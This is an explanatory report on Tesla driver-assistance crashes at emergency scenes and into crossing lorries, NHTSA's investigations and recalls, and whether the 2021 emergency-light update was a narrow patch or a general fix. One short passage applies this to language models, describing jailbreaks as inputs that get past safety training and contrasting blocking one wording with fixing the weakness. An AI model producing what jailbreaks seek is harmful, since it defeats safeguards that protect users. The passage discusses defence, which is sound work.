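# Scenario-specific patches and general fixes after driver-assistance crashes

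## Driver assistance, its two safeguards and two kinds of fix

A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers a car and controls its speed while a human watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. The levels come from SAE's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) and run from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Tesla has built two Level 2 systems. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, which Tesla calls Autosteer. Full Self-Driving (FSD), first labelled "Beta" and later "Supervised", also handles city streets.

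*An investigation into 16 Tesla ‘Autopilot’ car crashes just got more serious* (Krisher, 2022) describes a string of crashes since 2018 in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit vehicles at roadside emergency scenes. In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, opened an inquiry. A month later Tesla sent its cars an update that detects flashing emergency lights at night. Such an update may fix the weakness behind the crashes, or it may only handle the scenario that drew attention to that weakness. Telling which requires knowing how the car and its driver divide the work.

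### One stretch of motorway

On a motorway at 70 miles an hour, a Tesla on Autopilot uses cruise control to hold the set speed and to slow when the vehicle ahead slows. Autosteer detects the lane markings and nearby traffic and keeps the car in its lane, as NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains. The driver may do nothing visible for half an hour but is still driving, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarises as "You drive, you monitor." The system drives only from Level 3 upwards, and even at Level 3 a person must take over on request.

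Then the van ahead changes lane, revealing a stationary lorry 200 metres away. The Tesla will reach it in a little over six seconds. The car may detect the lorry and brake. If it does not, the driver may notice that the car is not slowing and brake instead. Level 2 driving relies on these two safeguards. The first is perception, in which the system detects a hazard and responds to it, and the second is supervision, in which the driver notices what the system missed. Under the formal definition (see the glossary entry *level 2 driving automation*), the driver "completes" the detection of objects and events and the response to them, so a system can miss things and still qualify as Level 2.

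The car hits the lorry only if the system and the driver both fail. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers Autopilot crashes from 2018 to August 2023, including 211 frontal-plane crashes, in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, object or person in its path. The agency says these crashes were severe because "neither the system nor the driver reacts appropriately". For 109 of them, it could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. This was five seconds or more in 59 crashes, long enough to travel over 150 metres at motorway speed, and under two seconds in only eight. In 82 percent of the 135 incidents with records of the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

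These figures leave out cases where the car or the driver noticed a lorry in time to avoid a crash, so they cannot show how often each safeguard fails on its own. Some crashes also don't fit the pattern. Besides the 211, NHTSA counted 145 crashes in which the car lost grip, for instance on a wet road, and 111 in which the driver seems to have unknowingly switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. In the skids, the car generally left its lane almost at once, so even an alert driver could do little.

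If the system misses a hazard with probability *p*, and the driver then misses it too with probability *q*, the chance of a crash is *p* × *q*. It is hard to improve one safeguard without disturbing the other. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 50, so one hazard in 50,000 ends in a crash. If better software cuts *p* tenfold and *q* stays the same, the risk also falls tenfold. But a driver who sees fewer mistakes may watch less closely, and if *q* rises to 1 in 10, the risk only halves, to 1 in 100,000.

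The numbers are made up, but the mechanism is well documented. Researchers have known since about 1950 that even trained operators struggle to stay attentive during boring tasks, and *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* applies this finding to cars. People who supervise automation that works well are diligent for a fairly short time, then come to trust it too much and react more slowly when it fails. Carmakers try to keep *q* low with driver monitoring, which checks attention through steering-wheel torque or a cabin camera and warns inattentive drivers. But a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of attention. In many of the crashes that Krisher reported on, drivers had their hands on the wheel as Tesla required and still took no action.

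### Patches and general fixes

A scenario-specific patch targets one recognisable kind of situation in which someone has noticed failures. A general fix changes a shared cause of failures, so it should also reduce them in situations nobody had singled out.

The difference between a patch and a general fix is one of degree. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* likens many companies' response to accidents to a game of "whack-a-mole", in which they fix symptoms but not the process that produced them. If a badly designed valve fails at a chemical plant, the plant can replace that valve, replace every valve of the same design, or change the purchasing habits that let the bad design in. Replacing every valve prevents failures in places where nothing has gone wrong yet, and changing the purchasing habits may also keep out faulty pumps. Replacing every valve is therefore a general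 fix compared with replacing one, but a patch compared with changing how the plant buys equipment.

Fixes to driver assistance also range from specific to general. Engineers can train the software to brake for flashing lights at night, for any vehicle stopped in the lane, or for any solid object. A change that keeps the driver's eyes on the road may be more general still, since it covers hazards that no engineer has listed.

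A fix can also generalize in different ways. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that fails to stop for a fire engine parked across several lanes at night with its lights flashing. It breaks the failure into problems with yielding to public service vehicles, caution around flashing lights, and driving in low visibility. Better driving in low visibility would also help with an unlit, broken-down lorry, while better yielding to public service vehicles would help with a school bus at noon. Someone has to find out which of these the car was bad at, and a crash report alone may not provide enough information.

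The paper's real-world example of a patch that failed to generalise is weaker than the argument it supports. The paper infers that the developer patched the fire-engine scenario after a fatal crash in 2023, because it found no later reports of such crashes. It then presents a 2025 school-bus "crash" as proof that the cause remained, but according to the article it cites, this was a test with child-sized dummies. The 2023 car was a Tesla on Autopilot and the 2025 car was a Tesla on FSD, so they may have run different software.

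The mathematical half of the paper is more useful, because it gives conditions under which breadth pays. Suppose there are *M* situations in which the car would fail, and they fall into *K* equal groups with one cause each. In every round one situation comes up at random. If the car still fails there, the engineers either patch that situation, with success probability *a*, or go for the cause of its whole group, with a lower success probability *b*. The expected number of rounds until no failures remain is:

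- for patching, (*M*/*a*) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*)
- for fixing causes, (*K*/*b*) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*)

With 1,000 situations in 100 groups, and success rates of 50 percent for patches and 10 percent for group fixes, patching takes about 15,000 rounds, while fixing the underlying causes takes about 5,200. The patchers spend most of their rounds waiting for unpatched situations to turn up. About half the rounds go on the last 23 situations, because each of those turns up only once in a thousand rounds on average.

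The advantage of a general fix shrinks as fewer failures share a cause. If every failure has its own cause, *K* equals *M*, and patching is better because each patch is easier to make than a general fix. Chang and colleagues accept that narrow work can suffice in that case, and also when the list of possible errors is short or the general fix is orders of magnitude harder. They also accept that an urgent failure may need a targeted fix at once. Their model assumes that all situations are equally common, which isn't true on roads. Where a few situations cause much of the harm, patching those few helps more than the formula suggests.

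The paper's argument extends to language models, which developers also revise after release when users find a failure. One such failure is a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its safety training should prevent. Developers can block that specific wording or fix the underlying weakness that lets many related wordings work.

### Three tests

Since "narrow" and "general" are relative, it helps to put the same questions to every fix.

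1. Does the fix act on a shared cause? The design alone can often answer this, before any results exist. A rule about flashing lights acts on a feature that some hazards happen to have. Better detection of stationary objects acts on something that many of the crashes had in common.
2. Do failures fall in situations the fix was not designed for? Machine-learning researchers can check with a held-out test, on cases they did not use to design or train the fix. On the road the nearest equivalent is the record of crashes elsewhere, before and after.
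3. Do failures return in the patched situation? A fix may be narrow and still not hold.

If a fix permanently stops the crashes into fire engines but doesn't reduce crashes into broken-down lorries, it has worked as a patch without repairing the car's perception.

Crash records are a poor way to measure any of this. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 percent of the crashes that US police report. Crash counts also depend on how much people drive with the system. Electrek's *Tesla cuts standard Autopilot, paywalls basic safety feature behind FSD subscription* (2026) reported that new Model 3 and Model Y orders in North America no longer include Autopilot as standard, so a later drop in Autopilot crashes could simply mean that fewer cars have it.

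Recurrence is easier to spot but has the same weakness. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, finished installing software in November 2025 meant to keep its cars stationary when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a case on whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the installation date. These cars have no supervising driver, so they depend more on perception. The failures continued after the fix, but we can't tell whether their rate fell without knowing the miles driven before and after it.

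Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining a driving system on a failure may not fix its behaviour, even in the same situation. He says nobody has settled why, but he suspects end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system goes from sensor data to driving decisions. With such a system, engineers may struggle to work out which training data would correct a bad behaviour.

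### How a fix reaches the car, and who checks it

Tesla can fix cars already on the road with an over-the-air update, which is new software sent through a wireless connection. Such an update can also serve as a recall remedy, the repair that a manufacturer files with the regulator to correct a safety defect. Tesla delivered the remedy for its December 2023 Autopilot recall this way (Electrek, 2024), so a recall doesn't always require a trip to a garage. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars by January 2026, or nearly 99 percent. That figure counts installations and doesn't show whether the remedy works.

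A manufacturer can also send out a wireless update without a recall. Tesla did so with the emergency-light update, and NHTSA asked it why. The distinction matters legally because a recall, according to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), obliges the manufacturer to report the defect within five working days of when it knew or should have known of it, notify owners within 60 days of that report, and then tell the agency for at least six quarters how many vehicles have had the repair.

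The same guide describes the stages of an investigation. NHTSA normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it requests technical data and complaints from the manufacturer and judges whether they point to an unreasonable risk. If the agency needs more information, it moves to an engineering analysis, which can include vehicle tests and questions to rival manufacturers. When the evidence supports a defect finding, the manufacturer usually files a recall itself, though NHTSA can order one. The agency may then open a recall query to determine whether the remedy was adequate. According to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, the agency aims to finish a preliminary evaluation or a recall query within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18 months.

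The Autopilot case went through every step. The preliminary evaluation of August 2021 became an engineering analysis on 8 June 2022, and Tesla filed the recall on 12 December 2023. NHTSA closed the analysis on 25 April 2024, after more than 22 months. The agency opened a recall query the same day, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), because cars had crashed after receiving the remedy and its preliminary tests of cars with the remedy had raised concerns.

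## The 2021 emergency-light update and the crashes it answered

The earliest crash that drew NHTSA's attention happened in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018, when a Model S hit the back of a fire engine parked on a freeway. The National Transportation Safety Board, which can only make recommendations, found that the driver had relied too heavily on Autopilot, according to the law firm Babst Calland's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla Crashes Involving Autopilot* (2021).

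By July 2021 NHTSA knew of eleven such crashes, which had injured 17 people and killed one. All eleven cars had Autopilot or cruise control on as they approached. Most crashed after dark, at scenes marked by emergency lights, flares, an illuminated arrow board or cones, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021). The latest crash, in San Diego, appears to be the one in KERO's *Tesla on auto-pilot almost hits California Highway Patrol officers*. That car passed several patrol cars, nearly hit a fire engine and missed an officer by a few feet before striking a parked SUV. Officers said the driver had fallen asleep, and she failed a sobriety test.

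NHTSA opened its investigation on 13 August 2021, covering an estimated 765,000 cars. It planned to examine how Autopilot detects and responds to objects and how it keeps drivers engaged. On 31 August NHTSA (2021) sent Tesla a long list of questions. It asked how Autopilot recognises an emergency scene, whether from flashing lights, flares, cones, reflective vests or vehicles parked at an angle to shield the crew, and how darkness affects this. It also asked about any relevant change that Tesla might send to its cars in the next 120 days, and Tesla sent one three weeks later.

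### What the update does

Tesla began sending out software version 2021.24.12 on 21 September, according to John (2021), in *Tesla Model 3/Y can now detect and slow down for emergency vehicles*. The release notes did not mention emergency lights. As InsideEVs reported, the feature came to notice through new text in the owner's manual for the Model 3 and Model Y. Tesla has since put nearly the same text in its Model S manual, with the proviso that the feature may not be available in every market. The manual describes this sequence:

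1. The driver is using Autosteer at night on a "high speed road".
2. The car detects lights from an emergency vehicle.
3. The car slows down, displays a message about the slowdown, sounds a chime and reminds the driver to keep their hands on the wheel.
4. When the lights pass by or "cease to appear", the car returns to its cruising speed. The driver can make it do so sooner by tapping the accelerator.

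The manual text gives no figure for the slowdown. One owner filmed his Model Y slowing from 56 to 46 miles an hour as it approached a police car at the side of a highway, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla on Autopilot slows down for police car with its lights activated*. That removes about a third of the car's kinetic energy. It also gives the driver nearly two extra seconds if the car slows 200 metres before the emergency vehicle. But a car still doing 46 miles an hour will hit a fire engine in its lane unless the driver or some other function brakes. The update adds a slowdown and a warning, and nothing in the manual text suggests that it also improved the car's detection of the fire engine itself.

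The fourth step might make the car speed up again with the fire engine still in the road if a passing lorry briefly hides the lights. The manual doesn't specify how long the lights must be out of sight before this happens.

Many dangerous scenes fall outside the update's conditions:

- any scene in daylight or on a slower road
- a scene marked only by cones or flares, or a police car with its lights off
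- a car on cruise control without Autosteer, although NHTSA's investigation covered crashes with cruise control alone
- an unlit, broken-down lorry at any hour

It is also unclear from the text whether the amber lights of a road-maintenance lorry count. Tesla promises little even when all the conditions are met, and warns owners in the same manual, "Never depend on Autopilot features to determine the presence of emergency vehicles."

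Tesla later improved its emergency-vehicle detection network with new data and better training, according to the release notes for FSD Beta 10.4, which The Driven (2021) reported on that November. The notes also list better handling of static obstacles. The network change extends the patch, while the obstacle change is closer to a general fix because it can also apply to obstacles without lights.

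### The recall dispute

On 12 October NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla again, this time about the update. The agency said that if a wireless fix reduces an unreasonable safety risk caused by a defect, the manufacturer must also file a recall notice. It asked whether Tesla intended to file one and, if not, what its technical or legal grounds were. Tesla had until 1 November to answer and could face fines of up to about $115 million if it did not.

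The dispute was over whether Autopilot had been defective before the update. NHTSA cited no safety standard that requires a car to detect emergency lights. But if Autopilot had been defective, the update was a repair sent out without the notice the law requires, rather than a voluntary improvement that needed no recall. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices*, Tesla had also refused in January of that year to recall about 135,000 cars whose touchscreens could go dark, then agreed a month later while still denying any safety threat.

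A recall would also have required Tesla to name the defect. The update could have been a complete remedy if the defect was that the car missed emergency lights at night, but it would have been too narrow if the defect was that the car failed to respond to stationary vehicles or let drivers stop watching the road.

NHTSA also asked which incidents had prompted the update, which cars had received it and why others could not receive it. For each earlier crash, it asked whether the update would have changed the timing or the outcome.

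That last question is the most useful for measuring a patch, but NHTSA reported no answer in its June 2022 summary or its April 2024 closing paper. Tesla shared little with the public during the investigation. Carrier Management (2021) reported that Tesla requested confidential treatment for its entire response to the August letter. Tesla did the same for nine responses to a later request, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Responses to Information Request sent to Tesla* (2022).

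### Sixteen crashes in detail

NHTSA published its own analysis when it upgraded the investigation in June 2022. It had dropped one of the original eleven crashes, because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. Some of the sixteen involved crash attenuator trucks, which carry a cushion at the back to protect road crews. All sixteen happened on controlled-access highways. The findings in NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) make it possible to piece together a typical crash, though the figures come from different subsets of the sixteen:

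- **About 8 seconds before impact**, the scene becomes visible to the driver. This is the average for crashes with video.
- **Between 5 and 2 seconds before impact**, the driver takes no evasive action. This was true of all eleven crashes with detailed data.
- **Immediately before impact**, the forward collision warning goes off in most of the crashes. Automatic emergency braking then intervenes in about half.
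- **Less than a second before impact**, on average, Autopilot gives up control.

All eleven drivers in the crashes with detailed data had their hands on the wheel. Nine of the eleven cars gave no driver-engagement alert (a prompt for the driver to show they are attentive) until the last minute before the crash. Four of the nine gave none during that final stretch of Autopilot use. Elsewhere in the same document, NHTSA counts only two drivers who received an alert in the last five minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. On either count, most of these drivers passed Tesla's attention check but failed to react to a scene in plain view.

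The update might have helped these drivers. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 250 metres in eight seconds, enough distance to stop with fairly gentle braking. If the cameras detect flashing lights about as early as a person can, the chime would sound several seconds before the collision warnings these drivers got. For someone looking at a phone, those seconds could prevent the crash. The reminder to keep their hands on the wheel would help less, since their hands were already there.

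However, the car in these crashes did not respond in time to a vehicle standing in the road, and the driver did not respond to it either, though they could see it. Unless the flashing itself interferes with the cameras, neither failure has much to do with lights. Both could have happened in the same way with an unlit lorry, and the update would have had no lights to detect. The first of the three tests is whether a fix acts on a shared cause, and by that test the update is a patch.

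NHTSA found similar behaviour away from emergency scenes. It examined 191 crashes of many kinds involving Autopilot, FSD or related features, and set aside 85 because of outside factors or insufficient information. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor was that the driver didn't intervene when needed or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was that the driver used the system in conditions that Tesla's manual warns about, such as snow or roads other than motorways. In 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed logs, the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before the collision. NHTSA therefore gave the next stage of the investigation the broad aim of exploring whether Autopilot makes drivers worse at supervising it.

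### Crashes after the update

Teslas have continued to hit vehicles at emergency scenes since September 2021. The four crashes below are the clearest candidates for a failure of the update, but none is conclusive.

| Crash | What the car hit | Was driver assistance on? | Did the car have the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert Center, California, January 2022 | An emergency or road-maintenance vehicle in the roadway | Yes, according to NHTSA | NHTSA did not state |
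| Walnut Creek, California, 18 February 2023 | A fire engine across two lanes, with lights flashing, at about 4 a.m. | Yes, according to data from the car | Not established, and doubtful for a 2014 car |
| Fullerton, California, June 2024 | A parked police car, just after midnight | Only the driver's word | Not established |
| Fairfield, California, 13 October 2026 | A patrol car in closed lanes, just before midnight | Only the driver's word | Police have not released the software version |

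A September 2021 crash in Petaluma could also belong on the list, but NHTSA gave only the month, so the crash may have happened before the update came out.

The Walnut Creek crash matches the update's conditions most closely. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that a Model S on Autopilot hit a ladder truck at 70 miles an hour on Interstate 680, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The driver had switched Autopilot on about 12 minutes earlier. *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Crash Into Fire Truck* reports that in court Tesla blamed him for ignoring the manual, repeated warnings from the car and the flashing lights in front of him. According to Carscoops, the family's complaint cites data indicating that he generally kept contact with the steering wheel. Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury could weigh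 these accounts.

The car was on a motorway in the dark and the lights were flashing, but it may never have received the update. NBC10 Boston (2024) described it as a 2021 Model S, while most reports give 2014. The driver bought it second-hand in 2021, which may explain the discrepancy. Tesla introduced the feature on the Model 3 and Model Y, and NHTSA's question about cars that could not accept it still had no public answer. If this car lacked the feature, the crash shows that the patch did not reach every Tesla, but it can't be used to judge how well the patch works.

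Chang and colleagues inferred that the developer had patched the fire-engine scenario after a fatal crash in 2023. But if they meant this crash, Tesla had released its emergency-light patch 17 months earlier.

An officer working at the scene of a fatal crash in Fullerton saw the Tesla coming, and he and a police dispatcher got out of the way in time, according to ABC News' *Tesla driver tells police he was using 'self-drive' system*. The driver said he had been on his phone with "self-drive" on, but police did not confirm whether he was using Autopilot, FSD or neither. The Tesla crashed near an intersection, so the road may not have counted as high-speed.

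The Fairfield crash is the most troubling of the four if the driver's account is true. The 22-year-old told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. The California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes of Interstate 80 with flares and cones while officers investigated a fatal accident. Several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing, according to the highway patrol's statement in Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026). The Tesla entered the closure at freeway speed and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside.

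The investigation is still open, and nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on, according to Digital Trends (2026). The car's data logs could show whether it was. If the driver's account is correct, the car did not stop at a brightly lit scene five years after the update, and the driver monitoring did not wake him. But FSD and Autopilot are different products, so a failure of FSD in 2026 wouldn't prove that the 2021 feature for Autosteer had never worked.

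Other crashes are even weaker evidence. People also hit emergency vehicles when driving without assistance, so a Tesla hitting one is not by itself evidence about Autopilot. CBS News' *CHP motorcycle officer injured in crash with Tesla on Highway 280* reports that a new Model Y hit a police motorcycle with its emergency lights flashing on Interstate 280 in September 2025. The crash happened at 1:40 p.m., and the update as Tesla first described it would not apply at that hour. It is also not established whether the driver was using any assistance. CBS News' *Oakland police officer on paid leave after alleged DUI crash* describes another Tesla that hit a patrol car at a night-time crash scene in Fairfield. Police arrested the Tesla's driver on suspicion of drunk driving.

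No crash in the table is known to have involved a working driver-assistance system with the update installed, in the conditions the update was built for. The third test, whether failures return in the patched situation, therefore remains undecided.

### Whether the update made crashes rarer

There is a good case for the update even if it is narrow. Tesla released it 39 days after NHTSA opened its investigation, whereas the recall aimed at driver attention took more than two years longer. Slowing near flashing lights delays a driver by only a few seconds, and, as Jalopnik points out, the law already requires it in some cases. It also protects police officers and firefighters standing in the road without a car to shield them. Torque News (2021) cites a figure from the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, of 8,000 injuries a year from inattentive drivers crashing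 into first responders.

Tesla advertised that the update would make the car slow down, and Drive Tesla Canada (2021) wrote that early examples worked exactly as advertised. Autoblog (2021) called the update a significant improvement. However, slowing for a police car at the roadside is a much easier test than avoiding a fire engine in the car's lane.

The best evidence in the update's favour is a large drop in crashes on NHTSA's list of sixteen. Eight of them happened between January and September 2021, and only one in the eight months from October 2021 to May 2022, compared with about seven expected at the earlier pace. However, the drop has several other possible explanations.

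The last months on the list may be incomplete because NHTSA learned of some crashes late. It learned of one 2020 crash only in March 2022, and of two from early 2021 through Tesla's reply to a separate request. But NHTSA had ordered manufacturers to report such crashes from June 2021, which should have made the later months more complete than the earlier ones.

Another possible explanation is chance. Tesla released the update after an unusual run of crashes, and such runs tend to end on their own, so any patch that follows a cluster of failures will look more effective than it is. The publicity could also have made some Tesla owners more careful near emergency scenes.

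The most basic problem is the missing mileage, as with Waymo's school-bus software. The update's effect depends on a rate, and a crash count gives only the first half of it:

crashes at lit emergency scenes at night ÷ miles driven on Autosteer past such scenes

In August 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles each car had driven with the system engaged, but Tesla requested confidentiality for its entire response. Even those mileage figures would not show how often the cars had passed an emergency scene.

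Later counts are even harder to use. In its 2024 closing paper, NHTSA grouped emergency-scene crashes with other frontal-plane crashes and gave no separate figure. It also concluded that gaps in Tesla's data left the true crash rate on Autopilot uncertain. The number of cars has also grown. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation began with 765,000 vehicles, and by March 2026 its investigation of FSD in poor visibility covered about 3.2 million, according to Digital Trends. The two investigations cover different systems, but if the fleet grew that much while the number of crashes held steady, the number of crashes per car would have fallen considerably.

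Comparing nighttime crashes into lit emergency vehicles with nighttime crashes into unlit vehicles would partly make up for the missing mileage. If the update worked, the first kind should fall relative to the second among cars that have it. More driving on Autosteer would tend to raise both numbers, so a change in their ratio would point to the update. If both fell together, the cause would more likely be something broader, such as better detection of stationary objects or more attentive drivers. The comparison requires the time, software version and object struck for each crash, all of which NHTSA asked Tesla to supply in August 2021, three weeks before the update went out.

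## Why the cars failed to see stopped and crossing vehicles

A driver-assistance system has three main parts, according to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a crash report by the National Transportation Safety Board. Sensors observe the surroundings, computers turn the readings into instructions, and actuators steer and brake. When something lies ahead, the computers have to:

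1. detect it in a camera image or a radar echo
2. classify it, for instance as a car, a pedestrian or a road sign
3. track it from one moment to the next, to estimate its position and speed
4. predict whether the car will hit it
5. decide whether to brake, and how hard

An error at any step can leave the car at full speed. In most of the sixteen emergency-scene crashes that NHTSA analysed, the collision warning went off, so the software had detected the obstacle, but too late. In two of the lorry crashes described below, the software gave no warning.

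### Why still objects are hard to detect

A car's radar sends out radio waves and listens for echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object, and the shift in its frequency gives the closing speed. Subtracting the closing speed from the car's own speed gives the object's speed along the road. For a Tesla doing 70 miles an hour, the results look like this:

| Object ahead | Closing speed (mph) | Speed along the road (mph) |
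|---|---|---|
| Van doing 60 mph | 10 | 60 |
| Parked fire engine | 70 | 0 |
| Lorry crossing at a right angle | 70 | 0 |
| Bridge or overhead sign | 70 | 0 |

Radar can easily distinguish a van traveling at 60 miles an hour from bridges and signs because the van is moving. But a stopped or crossing vehicle has the same speed along the road as a bridge or an overhead sign, and a radar that measures height poorly can't easily tell which of them the car will pass under. Apparent size isn't a reliable guide either, since the bottom of a soda can on the road can look like a large and dangerous object to radar, as Fortune (2016) reported. Engineers have therefore often made the software discount echoes from objects that appear still unless a camera confirms them.

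Driver-assistance systems miss some real hazards because their designers try to limit false braking, which annoys the driver and can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose a car passes 1,000 bridges and signs for every stopped vehicle in its lane. If its radar misidentifies 1 percent of them as obstacles, a car using radar alone brakes falsely ten times for each real hazard. Suppose also that the camera has the same error rate, that each sensor detects 90 percent of real hazards, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, it brakes falsely once for every ten real hazards, but it detects only 81 percent of them.

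Tesla's automatic emergency braking used this kind of agreement rule, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of an earlier Autopilot investigation. The two sensors' errors were not independent, which weakened the rule further. Tesla had designed both sensors for approaching the back of a vehicle travelling in the same direction. The camera's processor, Mobileye's EyeQ3, classified vehicles using a large collection of images of their rear ends, and unusual shapes could delay or prevent recognition.

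These systems could detect stopped vehicles. In 2016 NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes on a track behind stopped, moving and slowing vehicles, and both cars avoided a crash in most of the tests. But the agency runs its standard collision-warning tests at no more than 45 miles an hour. With firm braking, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from that speed and about 62 metres from 70 miles an hour. At the higher speed, the software therefore has to recognise the vehicle from more than twice as far away, when it looks less than half as tall in the image.

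Traffic can also hide an obstacle until late. In a "cut-out", the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals something slower or stationary, like the lorry hidden by the van in the motorway example. NHTSA considered cut-outs beyond the technology of the time and cited a warning about them in Volvo's manual for the 2016 XC90.

### Three lorries across the road

Crashes into crossing lorries are a good test of whether Tesla fixed its cars' perception, because much the same crash happened in 2016, 2019 and 2023.

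The first crash was near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A lorry turned left across the path of a Model S travelling at 74 miles an hour on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. The NTSB found no record that the software had identified the trailer, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

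According to NHTSA's report, both sensors could miss the trailer because the camera's image collection did not include the side of a trailer as a true target, and Tesla had not designed the radar to handle vehicles moving in the trailer's direction. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about their automatic braking systems up to the 2016 model year, and none said the systems were meant to handle crossing vehicles. The agency closed its investigation without finding a defect.

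Four months after the crash, Tesla announced a change to its perception software. Radar had previously only supplemented the camera, but Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) said radar could now serve as a primary sensor without the camera confirming what it detected. The radar hardware did not change. According to HotHardware's *Tesla Autopilot 8.0 Gains Radar-Centric Safety Upgrade*, the new software, version 8, assembled radar snapshots into a three-dimensional picture every tenth of a second and compared them with the car's speed to tell still objects from moving ones.

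Tesla planned a "whitelist" of harmless objects and their locations so that its cars would not brake for every bridge. At first, the cars would only collect radar data. They would not act on radar alone until the data showed that false braking would be rare. The Drive explained that the list would help the software distinguish an overhead sign from a lorry crossing the road.

This fix was general in design. A car that brakes for any large radar object not on the list does not have to identify the object, so the same change could help with a crossing trailer, a parked fire engine or a fallen load. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called it a "dramatic improvement" made "entirely through software", Fortune (2016) reported. He said the update would "very likely" have prevented the Williston death but would not necessarily bring "perfect safety", according to another Fortune (2016) article.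 Version 8 also tightened the warnings to drivers who took their hands off the wheel, and Musk's claim covered both changes.

On 1 March 2019 a Model 3 travelling at 69 miles an hour hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, about ten seconds after its driver switched on Autosteer. The car again neither warned the driver nor braked, and the trailer again sheared off the car's roof and killed him. According to Tesla's account in NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the cameras did not consistently detect and track the lorry, and their detections never matched the radar data.

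Tesla also told the NTSB that automatic emergency braking required radar and camera to agree. This seems to conflict with the radar-only approach it announced in 2016. Tesla may have meant that approach for other braking functions or for its older cars, or it may have dropped it. The NTSB did not establish which. Tesla added that it had not designed the braking to handle crossing traffic or to prevent high-speed crashes.

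In the third crash, which was fatal, a 2023 Model Y on Autopilot hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time. It did not report what the car's software detected.

| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 | Warrenton, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
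| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 | 2023 Model Y |
| Main sensors | Radar and a forward camera | Radar and eight cameras, three facing forward | NHTSA did not state |
| Light | Clear afternoon | Just before dawn | NHTSA did not state |
| Collision warning or automatic braking | Neither | Neither | NHTSA did not state |

The Williston and Delray Beach cars had different hardware. The Warrenton car probably had a third configuration, since Tesla had stopped fitting radar to new Model Ys in North America in 2021. The later crashes therefore show only that a similar failure was still possible after Tesla had changed the cameras and the software that processed their images, not that the 2016 update failed on the cars that received it.

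The deeper cause of both the Williston and Delray Beach crashes was that Tesla had built its automatic braking to recognise the backs of vehicles. After Williston, Tesla said that Autopilot had failed to perceive a white trailer against a bright sky. An engineer who took that as the cause might have worked on glare, which would not have helped with the lorry that crossed in the dark at Delray Beach.

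The failure therefore returned under the third test. Three crashes can't show whether it became rarer, because Tesla had many more cars on the road in 2023 than in 2016.

Tesla eventually expanded automatic emergency braking to vehicles crossing the car's path, including those that turn across it, according to release notes for software version 2022.45.5 published by Not a Tesla App. The feature worked both on Autopilot and in manual driving. Tesla's replays of past collisions of this type suggested that the feature would have mitigated 49 percent of them, which can mean a slower impact or no impact. It is unclear from the notes whether Tesla had used the same collisions to develop the feature. If it had, the replay was not a held-out test. It is also not established whether the Warrenton car had this software.

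In 2017 the NTSB recommended a remedy that did not require better perception, which was for Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Both Florida crashes happened on roads with cross traffic, for which Autosteer was not intended, according to Tesla's manual. The Delray Beach road had 34 side roads and driveways along five miles. On a motorway without junctions, a car will rarely meet a crossing lorry, whether or not it can detect one. Tesla said in another investigation that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them. The restriction would also not prevent crashes into emergency vehicles on motorways, where Tesla intends drivers to use Autosteer.

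### What flashing lights do to object detectors

The crossing lorries had no emergency lights, so lights cannot explain every failure. But emergency lights could make a stopped vehicle harder to detect than an ordinary one. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PaniCar*. The team included researchers from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel and the Japanese company Fujitsu.

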